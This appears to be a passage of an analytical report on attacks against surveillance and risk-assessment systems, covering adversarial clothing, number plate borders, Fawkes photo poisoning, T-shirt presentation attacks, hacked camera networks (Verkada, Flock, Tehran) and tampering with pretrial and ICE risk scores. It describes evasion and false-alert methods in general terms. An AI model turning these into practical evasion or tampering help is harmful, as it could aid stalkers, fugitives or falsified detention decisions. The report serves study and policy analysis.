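Many systems use thermal cameras at night, and printed colours do little to hide body heat. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing with patches that stay hidden until the wearer activates them, then appear within 50 seconds. Hiding the patches would make it harder for a guard to pick out the wearer in advance. In example scenes from a room, a shopping mall and a street, the wearer escaped a detector that combined visible and infrared images.

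### Hats, masks and make-up

A plain disguise such as a mask leaves every face matcher with less information, while a computed pattern adds misleading information that may affect only some models. A mask is therefore less powerful than a pattern against a known model but more dependable against an unknown one.

Masks made older face-matching software less accurate. In 2020 NIST tested software from before the pandemic on photographs with digitally added masks. The best programs failed to match about 5% of masked faces to another photo of the same person, up from about 0.3% without masks, and many otherwise good ones failed on 20% to 50%. Developers have since trained their software on masked faces, so a mask alone is probably a worse disguise now.

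The College of Policing lists other ordinary causes of missed alerts, including head coverings, smoking, eating and looking down. Glare, mist and dim light also reduce performance. In simulated street scenes by Huang and colleagues, a detector missed 6% of people in ordinary clothes on a sunny day and 31% on a clear night.

People can also avoid detection by taking advantage of a camera's position. *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (Shams, Nassi and colleagues, 2025) found that distance, angle, height and light all affected how confidently software detected pedestrians, and that some parts of a street were blind spots. Someone who knew these spots could choose a path through them without wearing anything unusual. The researchers' proposed countermeasure raised average confidence along such paths by only 0.05. When police announce their cameras with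 signs and marked vans, a wanted person can simply take another street.

The artist Adam Harvey designed dazzle make-up, which uses bold face paint and hairstyles to break up the contrasts that Viola–Jones, an older face detector, relied on. Sharif and colleagues noted that heavy make-up may evade the software but attract attention from bystanders and the police. Because Harvey designed it around one detector, dazzle make-up can also stop working when the software changes, as a computed pattern can.

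For most people who want to avoid a street camera, a hat and a downward glance seem a better choice than any pattern in these experiments, because they arouse little suspicion and require no knowledge of the model. A computed pattern has a clearer advantage where software must read something that people cannot legally cover.

### Number plates

Automatic plate readers find a plate in an image and then read its characters. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) attacked both steps with a printed border that sat behind the plate and covered none of it. They spent less than $100. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the software and suggested the two main technical ideas.

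The border reduced correct readings by an open-source reader by 49% across all conditions and by 60% in full sunlight. A second design was meant to make the reader report a particular wrong number, two characters away from the real one, and succeeded in about 14% of pictures. At night with a camera flash, the first design increased correct readings by 35%. The plate reflected the flash strongly and the border did not, which seems to have helped the software find the plate. This is a serious limitation because many real plate readers supply their own light, often infrared.

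Kalidasu and Ganapathy needed the plate reader's internal numbers to compute the pattern, and they made it for one car and one plate. They did not test a commercial plate reader. If a driver passed several cameras, at least one would probably read the plate correctly.

They argue that the border is legal in Texas, where the law bans coatings, coverings, stickers and illuminated devices that interfere with a plate. Courts there have treated a frame as illegal if it covers any of the text, and the border covers none. No court appears to have ruled on a border designed to confuse software, so its legality is unsettled.

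Other states have written broader rules. In October 2025, Florida made it a crime to attach material on or around a plate that interferes with reading or recording the plate. The penalty is up to 60 days in jail. The law also bans devices that flip, switch or hide plates, and makes it a felony to use one to commit a crime or avoid arrest. Legislators were mainly concerned about covers and flipping devices, but the words "on or around" could apply to a printed border too. Prosecutors would still have to show that the border interfered with the camera, and a driver could say it was decoration.

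These laws do little about the simplest method, which is to put another car's plate on the vehicle. The camera system then reads the plate correctly but identifies the wrong car.

### Altering photographs before anyone collects them

Some face recognition companies build their databases by copying photographs from the internet. *Fawkes* (2020), by Shawn Shan, Emily Wenger and colleagues at the University of Chicago, is a program that lets people alter their own pictures before posting them. The changes are hard to see, but they move the picture's template towards someone else's. A model trained on the altered pictures learns a false version of the person's face, so a later, unaltered photograph from a camera should not match it. This is a form of poisoning that people use to protect their own images.

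Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95% in their main tests and 100% against the commercial services they tried. If the company also had some unaltered pictures of the person, protection could fall to around 80%.

Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues made a strong case against relying on altered pictures in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). A person must choose the alteration before posting a picture, but a company can keep the picture for years and process it again with a better model. They showed that newer models could overcome the protection even when the models' developers had never heard of Fawkes. A company that did know about Fawkes could train a model on altered pictures to resist the alterations.

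A photograph protected with Fawkes has to fool every model that anyone applies to it in the future, whereas an ordinary adversarial pattern has to fool only the model in use that day. The photograph's owner can't recall the copies once a model defeats the protection. Fawkes could still delay recognition by a company that never updates its software, but it would not help much against a police watchlist, since police mostly use photographs that they took themselves.

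### Causing false alarms

Some attackers want a camera to report a person who is not there. Sharif and colleagues suggested that a person could confuse investigators by making several cameras far apart falsely detect them at the same time. Someone could also try to make a camera place a rival at the scene of a crime.

The simplest method is to show the camera a picture of the rival's face, for example on a T-shirt. *Detection of T-shirt Presentation Attacks in Face Recognition Systems* (2026) reports earlier findings that leading face recognition systems are highly vulnerable to these attacks. An officer who looks at the video will probably spot the shirt. The danger is greater when software stores matches automatically and an investigator sees only a name, a time and a place.

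*Ghost Attack* (2026) used a nineteenth-century stage illusion to impersonate a target, reflecting a faint image of the target's face between the camera and the attacker. The method fooled five open-source face recognition models and got past software designed to detect morphs and fakes. The equipment has to stand between the attacker and the camera, so the method would suit an unattended kiosk much better than a street.

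A group could also try to overwhelm the officers with false alerts. The four London deployments in January averaged about eight alerts each. If 20 protesters wore pictures of people on the watchlist and each walked past the cameras three times, they could produce 60 false alerts in an afternoon, and nearly nine in ten alerts would be false. They wouldn't need to see the watchlist, because police publish photographs of some wanted people.

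Raising the decision threshold might not help, because a good copy of a watchlist photograph could score higher than the wanted person's own face. Officers could dismiss most alerts from such copies at a glance, but they would have less time for the real ones. Software could also ignore faces that appear on people's chests.

Attacks on detectors can also flood a system with false detections. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe patterns that make software report people or objects that aren't there, which can distract operators, much like the stray cats in Comiter's example. Other attacks make a tracker swap two people's identities, so that a suspect's label ends up on a bystander.

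Operators can cause a milder version of the problem themselves. Immigration Enforcement's *Live Facial Recognition Policy Document* (2026) warns staff and suppliers against trying only to maximise the share of wanted people the system recognises, because this can greatly increase "unmanageable false alerts". Setting a very low threshold for a match would have this effect.

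## Why would anyone break into a surveillance network?

Unlike a person who wears a mask to defeat a camera, someone who breaks into the network behind it usually wants the system to work, because they are looking for somebody. Herpig traced the danger to the decisions that these systems produce, but this kind of intruder wants the records rather than a different decision. The records are more useful when the system is better at recognising faces and number plates.

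### From footage to an answer

Raw video is hard to use in bulk. Suppose a city has 1,000 cameras and keeps recordings for 30 days, a total of 720,000 hours. One person watching at four times normal speed for eight hours a day would need about 60 years to see it all. At 10 euros an hour, the viewing would cost 1.8 million euros. If the break-in cost 2,000 euros, the attacker would spend nearly all the money on viewing.

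Automatic search removes most of the work of going through footage. Machine learning turns the footage into entries, such as a plate number, a face template or a red jacket, each with a time and a place. A query then returns the entries for one person in seconds. A stolen login was once useful only to an organisation with a team of analysts, but with automatic search it is useful to one person with a grudge. AI hacking tools make it easier to get in, but in this example search matters far more, because going through the footage took more work than breaking in.

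Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted in SecurityWeek's *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, an Associated Press report, said that people who hacked cameras used to have to locate the target themselves, and that AI can now do much of that for them.

The 60-year figure overstates the difficulty for an attacker who already knows something about the target. If they know where the person works, the camera outside the office may be enough. Face searches also return false matches. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a search through a million stored faces returns about ten strangers. An attacker who knows the target's neighbourhood can discard most of them, but one who doesn't may follow the wrong person.

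### What each part of a network gives an intruder

| Part | What access to it yields |
|---|---|
| Camera | The view from one spot, sometimes with recent recordings |
| Link between camera and server | Copies of whatever the camera sends, which may include plate numbers or face templates |
| Storage | Past movements, for as long as the operator keeps the recordings |
| Analysis software | Answers about one person or vehicle, and sometimes the list of people the operator is looking for |
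| User account | Everything its holder may see and search, including other agencies' cameras if they share them |
| Supplier | The systems of many customers at once |

Individual cameras are often the easiest part of a surveillance network to reach. Security engineer Paul Marrapese told the Associated Press that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds worldwide. Many owners never set a password or install an update. Most of those feeds probably show nothing a spy would want, so the number is better evidence of poor security than of what attackers can gain.

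The links now reveal more because many cameras analyse the picture themselves and send the results with it. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that the security researcher Matt Brown found more than 150 number plate readers streaming openly to the internet. They broadcast each vehicle's plate, make and model as well as the video. Some surveillance cameras also transmit a template of each face, which software can use to identify people even when the picture is grainy.

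Surveillance cameras are supposed to be on private networks. According to Brown, the designers tend to assume that nobody hostile will ever get into the network, so they may not put passwords on the cameras. An intruder who does get in can then access the cameras with little further effort.

### One support account

Verkada, a Californian company, sells internet-connected cameras to customers including schools and hospitals. In March 2021 intruders found a customer support server that the company had mistakenly left exposed to the internet. The server held the credentials for an administrator account, which let them access customers' cameras as a support engineer would.

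The account gave access to more than 150,000 live cameras, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Equitable Relief* (2024). The department alleged that the intruder watched patients in psychiatric hospitals, young children at play and prisoners in their cells. Verkada's *Summary* of its own investigation reports 97 affected customers and at most 4,530 cameras that the attackers may have viewed through the main interface. The two camera counts are compatible, since the larger one includes every camera the account could open, whether or not the attackers viewed it.

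The attackers ran 15 searches for images of people, in five organisations, with People Analytics, a Verkada feature that uses machine learning. It lets a user filter pictures by gender or clothing colour and search for a matching face. A stalker with the same login could have found their target with a single search.

These intruders instead wanted to call attention to the dangers of mass surveillance, according to Fortune (2021), which named the Swiss hacker Tillie Kottmann as a member of the group. They told the news media about the break-in. Verkada learned of it when a journalist asked for comment, and cut off their access within two hours.

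An intruder who kept quiet might have stayed much longer. In December 2020 someone else had taken over a Verkada server and used it to attack other internet addresses. The company didn't know until Amazon, which hosted the server, alerted it more than two weeks later. That intruder seems to have wanted a computer to launch attacks from, and could have used any company's server.

In March 2021 a US grand jury indicted Kottmann over earlier break-ins. Verkada settled with the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 and agreed to set up a security programme with outside audits. It also agreed to pay $2.95 million, but that penalty was for unlawful marketing emails rather than the break-in.

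### Following one person through a city

In 2018 a hacker working for a drug cartel used Mexico City's cameras to follow an FBI official and identify the people the official met, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025). The FBI was then investigating the Sinaloa cartel, which Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán had led. The hacker had first picked out the official, an assistant legal attaché, while watching the US embassy, and had used the official's phone number to get call records and locations. The cartel used the information to intimidate and, in some instances, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses.

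The cartel could already track the official's location through the phone. The cameras also showed whom the official was meeting, which helped the cartel look for informants. Those people could be in danger even if they were not on a watchlist and nobody had hacked their phones.

The inspector general learned of the case from the FBI. Someone connected to the cartel reported the phone hacking, and the FBI's case agent reported the killings, so the details are less certain than those of the Verkada break-in. It is unknown whether machine learning played any part, and a patient person could have followed one official by switching from camera to camera. In a 2022 memorandum, the inspector general warned that facial recognition and data mining had made it easier than ever for criminals and foreign states to identify FBI staff and operations. The FBI then raised the threat to its top category of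 risk, but the 2025 audit found that the FBI's planning could still leave several weaknesses unaddressed.

The attacker in the Tehran case was a government, and it hacked many more cameras. On 28 February 2026 a joint American and Israeli airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The Financial Times first reported that Israel had used hacked traffic cameras to prepare for the strike. Two people then told the Associated Press that hacked cameras had contributed, along with other intelligence. A senior Israeli defence official told NPR that the hacked cameras had let Israel locate Khamenei, according to Michigan Public's *Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war* (2026).

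That is fairly strong confirmation that the cameras played a part. But all three people spoke anonymously, and an Israeli official may have wanted to advertise Israel's capabilities. The scale is less certain. One of the Associated Press's two sources said that almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked for years and that the information went to servers in Israel. Both sources mentioned at least one camera whose angle showed where people parked near the leadership compound. It's hard to say how much the other cameras added, particularly since the CIA had human intelligence on Khamenei, according to a Financial Times report that Berman cites in *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination*.

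Machine learning was probably involved, but apparently on the attacker's side. According to the same Associated Press source, algorithms helped work out people's addresses, their routes to work and who protected them. Haaretz reporter Omer Benjakob thought Israel had very likely used advanced methods for combining data that a layperson would call AI. NPR did not independently confirm this part of the story.

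If the algorithms were Israel's own, a city can't make its footage useless to a foreign state just by leaving out automatic search, because the state can copy the video and run its own software on it. Built-in search matters more to an intruder like the one at Verkada, who had a login and a web browser.

Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in Tehran in response to waves of protest, and its subway cameras use facial recognition to find women who break the headscarf law. Politicians knew the network was insecure. In September 2025 Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, said publicly that Israel controlled the cameras at the city's intersections. His warning did not prevent the use of the cameras five months later.

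### Distant attackers and peaceful streets

Israel and Iran had fought a war in 2025, but Russian military intelligence, the GRU, has also tried to reach cameras in countries that Russia is not fighting. In the NSA's *Russian GRU Targeting Western Logistics Entities and Technology Companies* (2025), security and intelligence agencies from eleven countries describe a campaign by the GRU's unit 26165, also known as Fancy Bear. From March 2022, the unit tried to get into internet-connected cameras by trying manufacturers' default passwords and probably by guessing others. A successful attempt returned a still picture and some technical details about the camera.

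In the agencies' sample of more than 10,000 targeted cameras, Ukraine accounted for 81.0% of the attempts, Romania for 9.9%, Poland for 4.0%, Hungary for 2.8% and Slovakia for 1.7%. These figures are for attempts, and the number that succeeded could be far lower.

The agencies judge that the unit likely used cameras near border crossings, military bases and railway stations to track aid on its way to Ukraine, rather than to get travellers past border officers. It also targeted logistics company accounts containing train numbers, container numbers and routes. With those details, the unit could use a camera at a crossing to confirm that a particular train had arrived.

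The agencies don't mention machine learning, so its role is unknown. Someone with a timetable can look at the right camera at the right moment without automatic search. But ten thousand cameras would produce 240,000 hours of video a day, so anyone who wanted to monitor them all would need it. The unit also used municipal services such as traffic cameras. If a town publishes its traffic pictures for drivers, anyone can view them without breaking in, so the town has no intrusion to detect.

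A Russian officer could not stand beside a Romanian railway line for a month unnoticed, but can try the password of a camera there from an office in Russia. Although Herpig was right that civilian systems do not operate in hostile territory, a border does little to protect their pictures.

Breaking into a camera gives an attacker less than controlling the ground it stands on would. The owner can shut the attacker out by changing the password or disconnecting the camera, as Verkada did with its intruders, whereas an army can't easily recover a sensor from enemy territory. The attacker also can't choose who walks past. It is probably best to treat a connected street camera as if both sides could reach it. Its owner should expect that an outsider may someday gain access, and limit what the camera stores and sends.

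Keeping cameras off the open internet helps protect them, but it depends on suppliers as well as the owner. Flock Safety, an American company that sells cameras and number plate readers to police, connects its devices through a private mobile network. *Flock Safety Cybersecurity* (Castaldo, 2026), by the company's security chief, reports that a mobile carrier moved some of the devices to a public network in 2025. Anyone on the internet could then find them.

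### A shared pool of number plates

404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* reported that anyone could access at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras without a password. These cameras follow people and can zoom in on faces. A reporter stood under one in Bakersfield, California, and watched its live picture on a phone. 404 Media wrote that strangers could also download 30 days of recordings and change settings.

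Castaldo disputes part of this, saying that nobody could control the cameras or alter recordings and that viewers saw no more than a person standing under the camera would. The second argument seems weak, because the journalists watched a man on rollerblades pass one exposed camera and appear on another minutes later, which a person standing in one place could not have done. They also watched from far away, where the man had no chance of noticing them. Flock fixed the network fault and added a login. The cameras use machine learning to track people automatically.

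In 2025 a researcher who had obtained one of Flock's number plate readers reported several weaknesses in it. Flock Safety's *Gunshot Detection and License Plate Reader Security Alert* acknowledges a debugging interface left switched on and credentials written into the software. The company rated the flaws low in severity because an attacker would need physical access to a device. Castaldo adds that the researcher's camera had never received the usual updates.

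An attacker can get physical access to unattended roadside equipment without much difficulty, but opening one camera does not necessarily give access to the central database. *Hackers took home a stolen Flock camera. What they found was massive* (Sinkewicz, September 2026) reported that hackers had examined a stolen device, and that a former Secret Service cybercrime expert saw no sign that they had compromised Flock's wider cloud network.

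A stolen password looks like the greater danger. In a letter to the FTC (Senator Wyden's office, 2025), Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote that Flock's network generates billions of vehicle scans a month. Police can reportedly search them by plate, make, model or bumper sticker. About 75% of Flock's police customers had joined a national search tool that lets each search all the others' cameras. Congressional staff found that malware had stolen the passwords of at least 35 customer accounts, and a researcher gave them a screenshot of a Russian-language crime forum where Flock accounts appeared to be on sale. At the time, Flock did not require multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity, such as a code, after the password.

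Sharing makes the weakest account everybody's problem. If each of *n* accounts has an independent chance *p* of having its password stolen, the chance that a thief has at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its password stolen, a police department with 20 accounts faces a risk of about 2%. Flock reportedly has more than 5,000 police customers, of which about 3,750 may share their cameras. If each of those had 20 accounts, we would expect about 75 stolen passwords, and any one of them could give access to all the shared cameras. Only the number of accounts per department and the theft rate are invented. A second login step cuts the risk sharply because a password alone no longer works.

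The stolen passwords and the forum advertisement are strong evidence that an outsider could have searched the database, but they do little to show that anyone did. Any such search would have relied on machine learning, which the readers use to convert pictures of cars into searchable entries.

### Searches by people with a login

An authorised user doesn't have to break in, and a curious or dishonest one can make a search look like ordinary work. The letter to the FTC also describes a case in Palos Heights, Illinois, where a federal Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) officer ran several Flock searches through a local police detective's account. The detective, who belonged to a DEA task force, confirmed that its members commonly used the same login. The department turned on multi-factor authentication only after a reporter identified the password sharing.

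The detective was authorized to use the account but misused it by lending it out. Sharing a login also undermines the main evidence against insiders. A search log is supposed to show who looked for whom, but in Palos Heights it would have attributed someone else's searches to the detective.

A national pool also lets officers search cameras in places with different laws. Audits and news reports found that immigration-related searches, and an abortion investigation from another state, reached cameras in states whose laws forbid such use, according to Atstupenas, a specialist quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In one case, a police chief hadn't known that the department had joined the nationwide search. The officers may have been acting lawfully in their own state, which makes such searches harder to prevent than password theft.

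Checking the log catches little misuse unless the checks are extensive. Suppose officers make 10,000 searches a month and 20 of them are improper. An auditor who examines 50 at random has less than a 10% chance of picking any of the 20, and would need to examine about 350 to have an even chance. The auditor may also fail to recognise an improper search, since an officer who looks up a former partner can type in the number of a real case.

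## Who gains from changing a risk score or a police record?

Police and court records are inputs to the risk scores that American judges see before deciding whom to release, and immigration officers use similar scores when deciding whom to detain. Anyone who writes those records can change a score without altering the software.

An officer who records a traffic stop that never happened commits fraud. An officer who picks the more serious of two plausible charges to raise someone's risk score is gaming the rules, perhaps without breaking any. An agency that changes how the score is calculated is making policy, which it may have the right to do. A person kept in custody as a result may have no way to tell which of these happened.

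### How nine facts become three scores

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) started as a statistical model. Its developers took about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 American jurisdictions and looked for facts that predicted a missed court date, a new arrest or a new arrest for a violent offence, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. They used logistic regression, which has the form

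ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ

Here *p* is the chance of the outcome, each *x* is 1 if a fact is true of the defendant and 0 if not, and each *b* is a number the model learns. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the corresponding fact multiplies the odds. Stanford Law School (2019) quotes the researcher Christopher Lowenkamp as saying that the team rounded the odds ratios and turned them into points, partly to make scoring easier.

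The points are no longer updated by machine learning. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the full, fixed table.

| Fact about the defendant | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
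| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
| Missed hearing more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

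The first two totals convert to scales from 1 to 6. In the last column, four points or more produce a "violence flag".

For example, police might arrest a 20-year-old for snatching a phone from a passer-by and book the case as theft. The 20-year-old has one misdemeanour conviction and missed a hearing last year. The conviction and the missed hearing give 3 points in the first column, which convert to a score of 4. Age, the conviction and the missed hearing give 4 points in the second column, which convert to a score of 3. The conviction gives the only point in the third column, so there is no flag.

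| What the file contains | Missed-hearing score | New-arrest score | Violence flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, with a correct record | 4 | 3 | No |
| Robbery instead of theft | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Theft, with a closed case still listed as pending | 4 | 5 | No |
| Theft, with the missed hearing deleted | 2 | 3 | No |

Robbery counts as violent, so it adds three points for someone this young and brings the total to exactly four. If the record wrongly listed the defendant as a year older, the flag would disappear. A clerk who forgets to close an old case can harm the defendant more than most hackers would think to, and a clerk could take a bribe to make the deletion in the last row.

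Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix linking these scores to suggested conditions of release, and the judge may depart from it, so the effect of a false entry will vary from court to court. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the tool statewide, and courts run hundreds of thousands of assessments a year, so even uncommon errors will affect many people.

### What people say in interviews

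Defendants can't change their past convictions by what they say, but some risk scores also depend on their answers to questions. COMPAS, a commercial product that courts and prisons in several American states have used, draws partly on a questionnaire. The news organisation ProPublica published a version with 137 questions in 2016. Staff filled in some answers from files and others from an interview. The interview covered matters such as whether the person's friends used illegal drugs and whether a hungry person has a right to steal, and a defendant needs no expertise to guess which answers look better.

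COMPAS's supplier has said that the risk calculation uses only six inputs and that most of the questionnaire is for planning treatment. The supplier keeps the weights secret, so a defendant can't easily work out which lie would lower the score most.

Some evidence suggests that lying matters less than one might expect. Jeremy Mills, Wagdy Loza and Daryl Kroner reported in 2003 that prisoners' answers to a self-report questionnaire still predicted reoffending after accounting for their wish to look good. But a prisoner answering for researchers has much less to gain from lying than a defendant hoping to be released that day.

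Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the American agency that detains and deports immigrants, also has a tool that relies on interviews. Its officers ask dozens of questions, which can take at least 30 minutes, according to the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) published the scoring rules after years of requests and a lawsuit. Living with close family, owning property and having a settled address all lowered the flight-risk score. In the first version, a person needed a score of −5 or lower to count as a low flight risk, so claims about home and family could matter a lot. Officers can check a marriage certificate more easily than they can check who lives at an address.

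Staff can also alter the answers they enter. The sociologist Angèle Christin, who observed American criminal courts, described in 2017 how some probation officers adjusted their entries until the tool gave the score they already thought was right. There is clearer statistical evidence from welfare, where Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover found in 2011 that after local officials learned the formula for Colombia's poverty index, scores began to bunch just below the cut-off for benefits.

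A probation officer who changes the answers entered into a risk tool may believe that the tool is wrong, and may sometimes be right. But a changed answer looks like any other answer. If the officer leaves the answers alone and overrides the score, others can later see the disagreement and ask for a reason.

Honest mistakes are just as hard to correct when the formula is secret. A New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez in 2016 after COMPAS rated him high risk. He found that staff had given the wrong answer to a question about disciplinary problems, but he couldn't show how much the mistake had affected his score.

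### Charges that police and prosecutors choose

San Francisco wanted PSA reports within 24 hours of booking, so that low-risk people could leave jail quickly. The district attorney's office took about 48 hours to decide what to charge, so the score was based on charges the police had chosen with almost no oversight.

Lum, Boudin and Price (2020) measured this effect in *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool*. They matched 1,916 assessments from a pilot in 2016 and 2017 to court records. For completed cases, they recalculated each result using only the charges that ended in a conviction.

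| Result | With the police's charges | With conviction charges only |
|---|---|---|
| Charges automatically rule out a recommendation of release | 29.4% | 8.7% |
| Violence flag | 20.2% | 9.3% |

In 27.4% of cases, the police's charges led to a stricter recommendation than the conviction charges would have. The automatic exclusions account for much of this. Under San Francisco's rules, a robbery booking alone led to "release not recommended", so the 20-year-old with the stolen phone would have received the strictest result regardless of their points.

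Some unproven charges are true, which makes the 27% too high as a measure of inflated charges. Prosecutors drop charges against some guilty people, and some defendants plead guilty in another case as part of a deal, which the main analysis counted as no conviction. The 27% may also be too low, because some inflated charges can end in conviction when plea bargaining starts from the original charges and people in jail plead guilty more readily.

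Lum and colleagues point out that an officer could choose a more serious charge to keep someone in jail, and that an arrest for one gun could become charges for three. The study does not measure intent, so how many officers did this is unknown. The data came from the public defender's office, where Boudin worked, but the recalculation is mechanical and reproduced the original recommendations in 97.4% of cases, so there seems little reason to doubt it.

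Unproven charges triggered an automatic exclusion for 24.5% of black defendants and 18.1% of others, but the final recommendation became stricter about equally often in both groups (27.2% and 27.5%). More black defendants already had one of the two highest recommendations before anyone considered the charges, which left less room for a stricter one. An auditor who looked only at final recommendations would miss the difference in exclusions.

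Newer versions of the PSA treat serious charges as additional guidance and leave detention out of the matrix, though many places still used something like the older version in 2020.

Prosecutors usually act too late to affect a defendant's first score, but the convictions they obtain can raise the next one. Suppose the 20-year-old accepts a deal for a felony conviction and a short jail sentence. If police arrest them again within a year, the conviction would add one point to the new-arrest total and the sentence would add two, raising the score from 3 to 5. There seems to be little or no evidence that prosecutors bargain with future scores in mind, and they have more obvious reasons to want a conviction.

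### When the agency changes the rules

ICE's Risk Classification Assessment adds up points for danger to the public and for risk of flight, and a grid turns the two totals into a recommendation. At first, the tool could recommend release, release on bond, or detention, or leave the choice to a supervisor. The weights came from written rules, and when Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind them, ICE produced none.

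In January 2014 ICE changed the scoring to bring it closer to the decisions officers were already making. Under the old rules, two minor traffic offences in five years gave four points, the highest total that still counted as low danger. The new limit was three, so the same driver became a medium danger. If the driver was also a low flight risk, the result changed from "release" to "supervisor to determine". But ICE also reduced the points for petty theft.

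ICE had no evidence that such drivers had gone on to commit crimes, but its supervisors kept overriding the tool. Once the result was "supervisor to determine", a supervisor could detain the driver without having to override the tool or explain why.

A second revision, in February 2015, followed the Obama administration's enforcement priorities. Entering the country without permission after 1 January 2014 now added 14 points for flight risk, and nine points were enough for the highest category. Ties to the community could take off at most six, so such a person could usually score no lower than eight, at the top of the medium range. Answers about family, true or false, had therefore lost most of their value. The revision also stopped counting most traffic offences, but it no longer recommended bond for anyone.

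In June 2017, under the Trump administration, ICE removed the recommendation to release from its risk assessment tool, which could then only recommend detention or leave the decision to a supervisor. Reuters reported the change a year later. According to ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'*, the Department of Homeland Security said it had made the change to match an executive order against "catch and release".

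The best figures on what followed come from the plaintiffs' expert in *Velesaca v. Decker*, quoted in Judge Alvin Hellerstein's opinion (Hellerstein, 2020). Among people whom the tool rated low for both danger and flight, ICE's New York office detained 53% without bond before 6 June 2017 and 96% afterwards. ICE denied having a policy of refusing release. It said that officers considered each case and that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 fiscal year involved people with a conviction or pending charges.

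That reply does little to explain the rise among people whom ICE's own tool rated low-risk. The earlier revisions had slightly changed the meaning of "low risk", but they came in 2014 and 2015. Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs would probably be able to prove the policy existed and ordered ICE to return to individual decisions.

The software's contribution is harder to determine. Officers could still release people after June 2017, and before then they had already detained about half of the low-risk group. They may have been following instructions, with the edit to the tool as one more sign of the new policy. *The Disappearance of Discretionary Detention* describes New York officers as having "manipulated the risk tool" by detaining low-risk people wholesale, but detaining someone despite a low score does not falsify the score.

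ICE had authority over its own tool, so the 2017 change was neither fraud nor an attack. The executive order was public, but the edit to the tool was not. Koulish and Evans (2022) call the tool's history one of "manipulation, subversion, and bias". A defender of ICE could answer that an elected government may decide whom to detain. That seems a fair defense of the priorities, but not of calling them a measure of risk, which makes a political choice look like a finding about the person.

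Later events suggest that rewriting or restoring a tool may matter less than the policy around it. In December 2020 the plaintiffs told the court that ICE was still using the 2017 version, according to NYCLU (2020). A 2022 settlement secured the right to an individual assessment, according to The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE*. In March 2025 the same lawyers alleged that the New York office had released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025).

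Since July 2025 ICE has also claimed that anyone who entered the country without inspection, however long ago, must stay in detention without a bond hearing. By October 2026 nine federal appeals courts had rejected this reading of the law and two had accepted it, according to the National Immigration Forum's *Reclassifying 'Applicants for Admission'*. The Supreme Court expects to hear the case in early 2027. Where detention is compulsory, a risk score has very little effect, so nobody has much reason to tamper with it.

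### False entries in police data

A false police record can change one person's score and, if it ends up in training data, other people's scores too. Developers train risk models on years of records about who reoffended, usually counting arrests because they can't observe crimes directly. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for example, includes citations in its "new criminal arrest" measure and does not require a conviction. A model trained on arrests therefore learns patterns in whom the police stop as well as in who commits crimes.

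In Connecticut, police must report traffic stops to a programme that looks for racial profiling. In 2023 auditors compared those reports with the tickets in the court system. They found at least 26,000 surplus records from 2014 to 2021 (3.2%) and at least 16,000 missing records from 2015 to 2021 (2.4%), according to the Office of Governor Ned Lamont's *Governor Lamont Commissions Independent Review of Falsified Reporting of Traffic Records* (2023). Connecticut Public (2023) reported that the auditors had "a high level of confidence" that at least 25,966 of the records were false.

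The audit followed news reports that four troopers had invented hundreds of tickets to look more productive. Those cases were plainly fraud, but the audit's wider total is much weaker evidence of fraud. The Independent quoted a remark that "a lot of it may have been inadvertent", and in 2024 an independent review ordered by the governor reached a similar conclusion about most of the troopers.

Whatever the cause, the errors made it look as if troopers had ticketed more white drivers and fewer minority drivers than they really had, according to Wilton Bulletin (2023). False records can hide one officer's conduct while hardly changing the state's average. Suppose minority drivers make up 30% of real stops statewide. If 3.2% of all records are false and every false one lists a white driver, the recorded minority share falls only to 29%. But if one trooper stops 100 drivers, 40 of them from minorities,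 and then invents 50 stops of white drivers, the minority share in that trooper's records falls from 40% to under 27%.

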